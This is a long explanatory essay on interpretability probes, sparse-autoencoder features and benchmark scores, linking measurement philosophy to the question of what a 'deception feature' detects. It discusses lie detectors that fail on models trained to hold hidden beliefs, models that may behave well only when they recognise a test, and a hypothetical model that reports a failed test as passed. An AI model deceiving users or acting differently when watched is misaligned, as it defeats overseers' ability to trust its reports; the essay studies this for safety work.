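# What interpretability probes and capability scores mean, and how that depends on background assumptions

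## What probes, features and capability scores are

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developers choose the training procedure, which then sets billions of internal numbers automatically, so even the developers need instruments to find out what the finished model can do and what happens inside it when it answers. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text and try to use them to predict some property of interest, such as whether the model is deceiving its user. Evaluators instead give the model tasks, grade the results and publish a score.

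Looking inside neural networks is an older practice than its recent fame suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first wave of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a network's internal numbers. Safety uses came later. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes how a diagnostic technique became a tool for monitoring models in use.

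Interpretability tools and capability tests both produce a number with a label, such as "deception: 0.9" or "software engineering: 60%". Whether the label fits depends on things the number doesn't show, including the examples used to build the tool or test, how the test was run, and what people mean by the label.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model handles text in small pieces, tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes every token through a stack of layers, and at each layer and each position in the text it computes a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. One such list is an activation. A model with 60 layers that processes a message of 200 tokens computes 12,000 activations along the way. They carry a lot of information about the computation, but, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised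 Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out, a human reader can make nothing of the raw numbers. (They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.)

The simplest tool for the job is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To build one for deception, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one: 1 if the model deceives in it, 0 if the model is honest.
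2. Run the model on every text and record the activation x at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
3. Find a list of weights w and a single number b such that p = sigmoid(w·x + b) comes out close to 1 for the deceptive texts and close to 0 for the honest ones.
4. Freeze w and b, record x for a new text, and compute p.

The expression w·x is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any total t to a number between 0 and 1. With a toy activation of three numbers, x = (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), weights w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 2 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 is 0.90. The fitting in step 3 is ordinary logistic regression. A program adjusts w and b to minimize a penalty called the loss, to which each deceptive text adds −log p and each honest one adds −log(1 − p). A probe that outputs 0.5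 for every text has a loss of 0.69 per text.

Since w has as many entries as x, you can picture it as an arrow in the space of activations, and researchers call it a direction. One cruder way to find a direction is to average activations, as in a hypothetical example from the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A researcher has a three-neuron network process many texts about cats, averages the activations to get (0.8, 0, 0.35), and takes the arrow from zero to that point as the cat direction. However the direction was found, the probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along it, so two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same p, however large the difference.

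The recipe leaves open choices that affect the output. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, trains a separate linear probe at every layer and averages those whose training loss falls below 0.6, which is not far below the 0.69 of a constant guess. It takes the activation at the last token before the marker that ends the model's turn. Some contexts push a probe's score up or down whatever the model is doing. To get around this, the paper starts the model's reply with "Yes." in one run and "No." in another, and uses the difference between the two probe scores.

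A probe is separate from the model, which computes x whether or not anyone fits a w to it. High probe accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), another survey, lists this among the standard limits of the method.

### How to grade a probe

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one.

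A deception probe's AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one deceptive and one honest text in which the deceptive text scores higher, with ties counting as half. For example, a probe might be tested on six texts that weren't used to fit it. The three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes nine pairs. The deceptive texts at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three honest texts, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The deceptive text therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give an average of 0.5.

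The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by ten leaves it at 0.89, although no text then scores above 0.09. So a high AUROC doesn't show whether an output of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of anything, or which threshold to use. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe flags two of the deceptive texts and one honest text. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still catches both deceptive texts, while lowering it to 0.35 catches the third deceptive text but keeps the false alarm. With only six texts, a change in one score can also shift the AUROC noticeably. If the honest text at 0.6 had scored 0.75, the AUROC would have dropped to 0.78.

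### Sparse autoencoders, features and their labels

A linear probe needs labels before training starts. With a sparse autoencoder, the labels come afterwards.

The motivation is that single neurons rarely match single concepts. In the same blog post's simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so no neuron means anything on its own. This overlapping storage is called superposition. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the model represents more things than it has separate directions for.

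A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network designed to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z = f(xE + a), where E is a table of learned weights, a is a list of learned offsets, and f is a function that leaves most entries of z at exactly zero. Its decoder then approximates the activation as x̂ = zD + c, using a second table D and offsets c. Training shrinks the gap between x and x̂ while keeping z sparse, commonly by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, where λ sets how strongly training penalises activity in z. If, for some token, only entries 12 and 407 are active, with values 3.0 and 1.5, then the rebuilt activation is 3.0 times row 12 of D, plus 1.5 times row 407, plus c. The thousands of numbers in the activation are now described as a mixture of two rows of D, which is called the dictionary, and each row is called a feature.

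Features start out with only numbers, because that formula doesn't refer to any concept. To name feature 407, researchers run the autoencoder over a large body of text, collect the passages where entry 407 is highest, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. If most of them show people lying, researchers name the feature "deception".

Liu and Deng object that such descriptions tend to be broad summaries of whatever text turned up together, and that even an accurate one doesn't show what changes in the model's computation when the feature switches on. The blog post gives the example of a feature that researchers had named "God", which responded to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no visible connection to the label.

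Some features may have no meaning for a label to capture. Liu and Deng tried to check this without using any texts. For each feature, they computed which output tokens its row of D makes more likely. One feature, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens resemble one another in spelling and in the model's internal representation, and if its effect concentrates on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features passed in two sizes of Gemma-2, an open model family from Google. This does not show that the other three quarters are meaningless, because Liu and Deng chose the cutoffs themselves, and a feature for something as diffuse as deception might well fail a test that looks for near-synonyms.

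### Steering

Researchers assign labels by observation, but they can also intervene by steering. They add a direction or feature to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. Steering changes x to x + αv, where v can be a probe's direction or a feature's row of D, and α sets the strength and sign. To switch feature i off completely, the researcher subtracts zᵢ times its row.

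To check their semantic features, Liu and Deng took 100 at each layer they tested. They ran the model on the prompt that activates each feature most, switched the feature off, and measured the change in the model's raw score for the token most closely tied to it. For comparison, they switched off a non-semantic feature of matching size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. This is good evidence that the semantic features push the model towards the words tied to them, but it doesn't show that a feature labelled "deception" is involved in deceptive conduct.

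Developers also steer models in safety testing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model) covers audits in which testers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves worse with those representations inhibited, it may have behaved well in the ordinary tests partly because it recognised that they were tests.

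### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The score is the average grade, (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n, where gᵢ is the grade on task i, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model that passes 60 tasks out of 100 scores 60%.

An average score depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that half of the 100 tasks are short and half are long, and that the model passes 45 of the short ones and 15 of the long ones, for a score of 60. With the same pass rates, it would score 18 + 24 = 42 on a benchmark with 20 short tasks and 80 long ones. The score also depends on the grading rule. If a task counts as passed when any one of three attempts succeeds, a model with a 26% chance on each attempt, independently of the others, will pass about 60% of the tasks.

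### Readings and measurement results

Philosophers of measurement have a distinction that fits these cases well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets it out in its discussion of model-based accounts, which became prominent in the early 2000s. A reading is a state of the instrument when the process is over, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire. A measurement result is a claim about the object, for example that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. Getting from one to the other takes assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration. A metal rod lengthens in the heat, so anyone who measures with it on a hot day has to correct for that, and the correction comes from a theory of thermal expansion. With different assumptions, the very same reading supports a different result.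 (The "model" in "model-based" is a simplified description of the measuring process, and has nothing to do with language models.)

Suppose, then, that a probe outputs 0.9 for some message. This is a reading. "The model is probably deceiving the user in this message" is a measurement result, and it needs at least the following:

- The activation comes from the same language model, layer and token position as the activations that the researchers used for fitting.
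- The training labels marked deception, and not something close by. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports on one kind of probe that detects whether the model is operating under instructions to deceive, regardless of whether the deception came off.
- No other property, such as a style of writing, went along with the label closely enough for the probe to track that instead.
- Whatever separated the two groups of training texts also separates deceptive from honest messages in the new setting.
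- The output is a calibrated probability, and deception is about as common in the new setting as it was in the training set.

The last assumption is easy to overlook and can change the result greatly. Suppose half of the training texts were deceptive, and nine in ten comparable texts with an output of 0.9 were deceptive too. An output of 0.9 is then nine times as likely for a deceptive text as for an honest one. If only one message in a thousand is deceptive in actual use, and everything else stays the same, the odds that a message with the same output is deceptive are 9 × 1/999, which is a probability of a little under 1%.

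"Passed 60 of 100 tasks" is a reading too. Someone who concludes that the model can do about 60% of the work of some kind is relying on other assumptions:

- The grader was right. If it wrongly failed one correct solution in ten, and never passed a wrong one, the model really solved about 67 tasks.
- The tasks are a fair sample of that kind of work. Even if they are independent random draws, chance alone leaves a margin of roughly ten points either way.
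- The model had not met the tasks or their solutions in training.
- The model tried, and its tools and number of attempts resembled those it will have in use.

Going from "can do 60% of such tasks" to "has this much ability" requires another inference, because ability is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from indicators. Psychologists have long made such inferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them using a questionnaire on English comprehension. One of the simplest statistical models for this, the Rasch model, sets the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. On tasks of difficulty 0, a pass rate of 60% implies an ability of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. On tasks of difficulty 2, the same pass rate implies an ability of 2.4. The number of tasks passed isn't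 enough to distinguish these abilities without some information about difficulty. Even a model that fits the answers perfectly doesn't establish which ability the questions measure. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

### Monitors, safety decisions and forecasts

People act on these inferences. Probes appeal to developers as monitors because they take little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and a probe can use them without a second language model having to process the full output. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

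*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, for use in auditing and monitoring. Across 31 open models instructed or otherwise prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. But both probes lost much of their accuracy on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs through training, and whose written reasoning confirmed that they believed the opposite of what they said. This result contradicts the assumption that if a detector works on prompted lies, it will also work on trained ones. The paper concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

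FAR.AI is more optimistic. *SynthDeception* (2026) summarizes FAR.AI's earlier paper as showing that probes can catch deception and sabotage in test environments better than frontier-model monitors that see only the actions. Both findings can be true, because outperforming another monitor in a test environment requires less than establishing what a model believes, though it may be enough for some purposes.

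Developers use test results in decisions about release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons (the company's level CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic reached this judgment because the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts, and it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

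Assigning a level from the scores takes judgement, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a later system card, quotes results from an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the new model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below CB-2, but complains that nobody has stated which higher number would have put it above.

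Forecasters plot scores against release dates and extend the line. They often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Fitting a straight line to plain pass rates is already a substantive assumption. Under the Rasch model with tasks of equal difficulty, going from 30% to 60% takes a gain in ability of about 1.25, while going from 60% to 90% takes about 1.8, so equal jumps on the chart represent different amounts of progress.

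## How a measured term gets its meaning, and whether "deception feature" has a fixed one

Every instrument relies on a law that connects its readings with the property it is supposed to measure. A thermometer's law connects the height of a column of liquid with temperature, and a deception probe's connects a weighted sum of activations with deception. Checking such a law requires a way of measuring temperature, or deception, that doesn't already rely on it. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal 2013) illustrates it with mass. A physicist needs a reliable way of measuring mass to test a theory of mass, but to show that her method is reliable, she needs to know how mass relates to force and motion, which is part of the theory she wants to test.

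The problem concerns meaning as well as evidence. A symbol in an equation, or a name for item 407 in a feature dictionary, has no link to anything observable until someone connects it to a measurement procedure. If that connection is part of what the term means, a researcher who changes the procedure may then be talking about something else. Temperature is a good first example because scientists eventually got around the problem well enough to build good thermometers.

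### Checking a thermometer without a better one

NYU's course notes *Inventing Temperature*, which follow Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same title, describe a circular problem in measurement. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X but can't observe it directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), but she can't test the form of f without knowing the values of both X and Y.

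Early thermometer makers met this problem in practice. Suppose someone marks three thermometers at 0 in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water, divides the space between evenly, and puts all three in the same baths:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The alcohol rises 22 divisions over the first quarter of the mercury scale and 30 over the last. The alcohol therefore seems to expand unevenly if the maker takes mercury as the standard, but the mercury does if the maker takes alcohol as the standard. The maker would already need to know the temperature to find out which fluid expands evenly with it.

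In 1772 Jean-André De Luc used mixtures of water to test which fluid made the most accurate thermometer. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should mix to a temperature halfway between them, so a good thermometer should read halfway. On De Luc's scale, water boiled at 80. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water read 38.6, 33.7 and 19.2. He wrote that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers.

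De Luc's calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. Suppose instead that a kilogram of water needs 1 unit of heat per degree below 50 and 1.1 units per degree above it. A kilogram at 0 and a kilogram at 100 then reach about 52.3 when mixed, so a thermometer that reads 50 is wrong. De Luc couldn't measure how much heat each degree takes without a thermometer. He also couldn't get the answer from a theory of heat, because the theories conflicted. John Dalton's implied that real mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

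Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5, and one made of ordinary glass read 354. But two air thermometers that Regnault had filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340.

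This test needs very little theory, but it does assume what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two thermometers of one type disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the test doesn't require knowing which. But agreement doesn't establish correctness. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals. Two types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with each other, and the test would then have given no reason to prefer either. Even among gas thermometers, one containing a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer at about 320 degrees.

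William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought the air thermometer was good enough for practical work, but he wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. His 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" and proposed basing a new one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. In that theory, heat does work as it passes from a hot body to a cold one, much as water does in falling through a mill, and the work a perfect engine gets from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat yields the same work in descending one degree anywhere on the scale.

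Carnot had also assumed that the engine uses up no heat, just as a mill uses up no water. James Joule persuaded Thomson that engines convert some of the heat into work, and Thomson changed his definition. The new one, from 1854, was T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂, where Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives off at T₂. If such an engine takes in 400 units and gives off 300, the temperature of its hot side is 4/3 that of its cold side. The change of theory shifted the readings considerably. According to the notes on Chang's fourth chapter in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a body at 200 on the air thermometer is at about 180 on Thomson's 1848 scale, but within 0.2 degrees of 200 on his 1854 scale, counted from melting ice.

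Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule applied the definition another way. They forced gases through a narrow opening and used the slight cooling to work out how far each gas departs from an ideal gas, which would follow the absolute scale exactly. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier later corrected the air thermometer in rounds. They first treated its readings as absolute temperatures, used them to estimate a correction, applied it, and could then repeat the process with the corrected values. Each round starts from slightly wrong values, but Chang defends the method because each stage improves on the one before. Someone still has to check that the corrections shrink and that readings from thermometers with different gases converge.

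### Definition by procedure and definition by convention

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, faced the coordination problem in his laboratory when his apparatus produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before and every known gauge broke down. In 1927 he proposed that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes him. Length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are then two concepts. If the two operations agree wherever both are possible, scientists may use one word for both, but only for convenience. This position, called operationalism, removes the circularity. Mercury expands evenly with mercury-temperature by definition, so nobody has to find out whether it does.

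Some interpretability papers follow Bridgman in defining a term by the procedure that measures it, at least within an experiment. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's response as deceptive if the model doesn't reveal a secret key. Its procedure steers one feature at a time and records it as a "deception feature" if the steering flips the outcome, which yielded 112 such features. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) instead defines deception as deliberately giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one, and looks for features in DistilGPT-2, a very small model. Bridgman would give these two kinds of deception different names, since a model that keeps a secret without saying anything untrue is deceptive under the first definition but not the second.

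If a procedure defines a concept, however, the procedure can't be wrong about it, as the philosopher Donald Gillies objected. In the secret-key experiment, for example, the rule taken literally also counts a feature as a deception feature if steering it turns the reply into gibberish, because gibberish doesn't reveal the key. Calling that a mistake requires an idea of deception that goes beyond the rule. Carl Hempel also objected that a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with endless concepts and no simple theory to connect them. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his slogan went too far when taken out of context. Many psychologists kept operational definitions anyway, as provisional tools that they expected to revise.

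Bridgman's caution about shared names still has some merit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) compared two ways of identifying a feature. Some features were labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate them most. Steering those features switched a Qwen model to a contemplative voice and a Gemma model to a collective "we". The two methods disagree here, so they don't meet Bridgman's condition for using one word for both.

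Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard fluid, a view that gives convention a smaller role than Bridgman gave operations. Hans Reichenbach developed this into a theory of coordinative definitions, rules that connect a theoretical term with something measurable. For example, he took the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved to be a rule for using "equal in length", because no experiment would reveal a force that stretched every object equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such rules supplement a concept's theoretical definition rather than replace it, so Reichenbach avoids many of Bridgman's difficulties. The paper *Coordination and Measurement* finds a stronger idea in Reichenbach's 1920 work, that without some principles of this kind there would be no distinct magnitude to measure.

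An interpretability lab could adopt a coordinative definition of "the deception direction" as whatever logistic regression finds at layer 20 on a particular dataset. No experiment could refute that definition. Tal objects that actual standards don't arise this way. The choice of air over mercury in thermometers rested on Regnault's detailed experiments, and later standards gradually improved on earlier ones. A conventionalist can describe the replacement of a standard only as a change in usage. On the conventionalist view, a lab that replaced a bad dataset with a good one would change what it means by "the deception direction" without learning anything about deception.

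### Meaning from a place in a theory

Reichenbach's account depends on a distinction between statements true by definition and statements of fact. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can draw this distinction without circular reasoning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) takes up his argument in discussing what features contribute to the meaning of words. Quine proposed holism instead, the view that a term gets its meaning from its place in a whole theory.

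Part of the case for holism rests on Pierre Duhem's point that an experiment tests several hypotheses together. If a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ and A₂ together imply an observation O, and O doesn't occur, then at least one of the three is false, but it doesn't follow that H is. Suppose a probe outputs only 0.1 for a message that a researcher has labeled a lie. The probe's direction may have nothing to do with deception, but the researcher may also have mislabeled the message or taken the activation from the wrong token, or the model may have believed what it said.

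David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), turned the idea into a procedure. He writes the whole theory as one long statement T(t₁, …, tₙ), where the t's are the new terms, and then replaces each new term with a variable to get T(x₁, …, xₙ). The new terms name whatever makes this second statement true. For example, a toy theory might be that a state x arises when the model believes one thing and aims to have the user believe the opposite, and that x makes the model assert the opposite. If exactly one internal state fits this description, "deceptive intent" names that state. If none fits perfectly, Lewis lets the term name something that comes near enough.

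The toy theory uses the terms "believes" and "aims", which themselves need explaining. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this problem with another of Lewis's projects, radical interpretation, which tries to work out what a person believes, desires and means from the physical facts about them. Lewis's version allows facts about internal mechanisms as evidence, so a researcher could in principle interpret a language model in the same way. But the label on a single feature would then depend on an interpretation of the whole model.

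If holism is right and every link in a theory contributes to meaning, two researchers who differ about any part of the theory mean different things by "deception" and only appear to disagree. Holism may avoid this problem if links contribute by degree. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* describes a graded view of word meaning inside a model, in which a feature contributes more to a word's meaning the further the word's internal representation is displaced in that feature's direction. Researchers' labels could work similarly, so that a small change in theory would change a label's meaning only slightly. Researchers with different theories could then still disagree, but whether they mean the same thing would be a matter of degree.

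### Meaning from sample cases

People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry. Hilary Putnam explained this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) by saying that speakers in effect point at samples, and that the word applies to anything with the same underlying nature as most of them, which turned out to be H₂O. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of gold and heat in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone with a false theory of water still talks about water, and a chemist can discover that a liquid everybody called water was something else. By this standard, Thomson had two theories of the same quantity in 1848 and 1854.

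This causal account fits well with realism about measurement, the view that instruments estimate properties that exist whether or not anyone measures them. Realists point out that scientists talk about accuracy and try to reduce error, which is hard to make sense of unless there is something for a measurement to be wrong about. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts a realist position as a working hypothesis. It supposes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, and it counts the success of a measurement model as evidence that the attribute the model is meant to measure is real.

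Pointing is a poor way to convey meaning, though. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers, or a rabbit in that position. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), a philosophical paper on opaque algorithms, observes that supervised learning has the same problem, because it shows a machine one labeled object after another. Water is an easy case because one chemical structure explains so much about the samples. Jade is harder because the stones that people called jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

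### The model-based view

Chang, Tal and Bas van Fraassen think scientists work out what temperature is at the same time as they work out what counts as measuring it, using each answer to help correct the other rather than looking for a starting point outside the circle. Van Fraassen describes a measurement on two levels. Physically, an object interacts with an apparatus and leaves it in some state, such as a pointer position. In the abstract, a background theory supplies a space of possible states for the object, and the pointer position narrows that space to a region. That is why one reading can support different results, as with the metal rod on a hot day.

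On the model-based view, a good result rests on assumptions that fit what else scientists know, and it agrees with the results of other instruments. But instruments can also agree because they share a fault, as two probes will if they learned from the same mislabelled texts. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) raises a further difficulty for instruments that are themselves trained models. The trained function determines how observations become numbers, but several functions are acceptable, and which one a researcher gets depends partly on the learning method's built-in biases. The model-based view is mostly about how people gain knowledge by measuring, and it leaves open whether the readings all reflect one property.

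### An argument against fixed content

Someone who doubts that "deception feature" has a fixed meaning can put the case like this:

1. What counts as applying a label correctly settles what the label means.
2. The theory that links activations to deception settles what counts as applying "deception feature" correctly.
3. Researchers are still revising that theory.
4. So "deception feature" has no fixed meaning.

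There is a gap between (3) and (4), because a revision needn't change how anyone applies the label. Going from the air thermometer to Thomson's 1854 scale changes a temperature of 200 degrees by less than 0.2 degrees, and makes hardly any true statement about hot and cold bodies false. The sceptic needs revisions that change which features qualify for the label, and there seem to be some. The features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered keep their old label if it depends on their top-activating texts, but lose it if it depends on the effects of steering. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the words "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different target quantities in different papers.

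Premise (1) is fairly safe, because an objection to it based on Wittgenstein would leave meanings even less fixed than the sceptic claimed. The objection is that any rule for applying a word needs an interpretation, which is another rule, and so on without end. If that's right, correct application has no firm basis at all.

Bridgman could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. He would say that researchers who revise the procedure replace one concept with another. Each concept has a fixed meaning, and only the word carries over. This view is consistent, but a developer who replaces a deception probe wants to say that the new one is better at detecting deception. Bridgman's view rules that out, because there is no single thing that both probes were meant to detect.

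One can also reply that only part of the theory belongs to the term's meaning. Perhaps "deception aims at a false belief" belongs to it and "deception shows up at layer 20" doesn't, so researchers can revise their views about layers without changing what the term means. Quine would ask for a principled way to sort the two kinds of claim, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. But a lab can manage without a general principle by publishing a list of the claims it treats as definitional, which fixes the label's meaning until the list changes. Publishing the list doesn't settle whether feature 407 satisfies the definition.

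The causal theorist objects that (2) confuses the evidence for applying a label with what makes the label correct. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the example of a thermometer reading, which is good evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain claims about such thermometers are true, whether or not the investigator has ever thought about them. But false beliefs about thermometers don't change the patient's temperature. Similarly, a theory of activations affects what a researcher may infer from a probe, but whether the conclusion is true depends on the facts about the model.

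I think this objection succeeds if the sample cases have one relevant property in common, and with deception they may not.

The objection holds only to the extent that the condition does. Suppose researchers explain what they mean by "deception" by pointing to 1,000 replies in which a model, instructed to mislead, told a user something false. In every reply, the model followed an instruction to mislead, contradicted what it had represented as true, tried to give the user a false belief, and said something false. When two such properties agree on all the training examples, which is called aliasing, the examples can't determine which of them the label refers to.

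Pointing at the replies doesn't determine which property "deception" refers to, because the candidates can belong to one causal chain: the instruction leads to the aim, and the aim leads to the false statement. A causal theorist might answer that the word refers to whichever property produces the high probe scores, but this doesn't single out one of the three.

More experiments can rule out some candidates. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also point out a limit: if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the quantities that a method recovers won't correspond to either one separately. In general, evidence narrows the explanations down to a class that fit it equally well. So it is partly an empirical question, and still an open one, whether deception in language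 models will turn out to be like water, with one property behind the samples, or like jade.

### Two laboratories with one direction

Two hypothetical laboratories differ only in how they define deception. They use the same language model, the same 1,000 training replies and the same direction, so they get the same reading for every message.

Laboratory A takes its definition from *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which adapts one from psychology. Under this definition, a model deceives if it deliberately conceals or fabricates information to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. Laboratory B follows *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, which treats deception as material misrepresentation in conversation. Its auditors compare the system's commitments with a reference basis and make no claim about intent or private belief. Role-play and fiction don't count if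 the system clearly signals them. In all 1,000 training replies, the model deliberately told the user something false and important, so both definitions give the same labels.

The laboratories then run the probe on new messages, and it outputs 0.9 for four of them:

| Message | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows that a software test failed and tells the user that it passed. | Deceptive | Deceptive |
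| The model wrongly believes that it saved the user's only copy of a file, and says so. | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| The model believes that a server is down and, to mislead the user, says that it is up. The server is in fact up, and the log confirms it. | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| The user asks for a story, and the model writes one about a con man. | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

Both laboratories report that the probe was right about two messages out of four, but they disagree about the file and the server. Anyone who compared only the totals would think the laboratories had replicated each other's finding. Each laboratory read the probe correctly and applied its own definition correctly. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which two labels on the same reply are both correct because they are answers to different questions.

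*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "feature": the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network that carries a representation, and the content, which is what it represents. The laboratories share a candidate vehicle, the direction, but disagree about its content, and nothing in the weights w will settle the disagreement.

An operationalist must decide which operation defines the term. If it is running the probe, the laboratories share one concept, and the story about the con man is deceptive by definition. If it is checking messages against a written definition, they have two concepts and no dispute. Reichenbach would see two conventions. Putnam would expect both laboratories to be talking about whatever underlies their shared samples, so one of them might have the wrong definition, but these samples fit both definitions equally well. The model-based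 view describes the case most naturally. A reading of 0.9 narrows down the possibilities, but A divides those possibilities by intent and B by misrepresentation, so the same reading supports two results.

The laboratories could still test which definition better describes what their direction responds to. They could collect several hundred messages like the one about the file and several hundred like the one about the server, along with honest messages for comparison. If the server messages mostly scored high and the file messages low, that would favour A's definition, and the opposite pattern would favour B's. Laboratory B wouldn't have to give up its definition if the results favoured A's. An auditor who needs to know whether users received false information about their files would still have good reason to ask that question, but would need a different probe to answer it.

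## What "deception" is supposed to cover

Saying something false, believing it to be false, and trying to mislead the listener usually go together. The two laboratories disagreed about the file and the server because those cases did not involve all three. Philosophers have worked to distinguish them, and anyone deciding which replies a deception detector should flag needs the same distinctions.

### Falsehoods, lies and misleading truths

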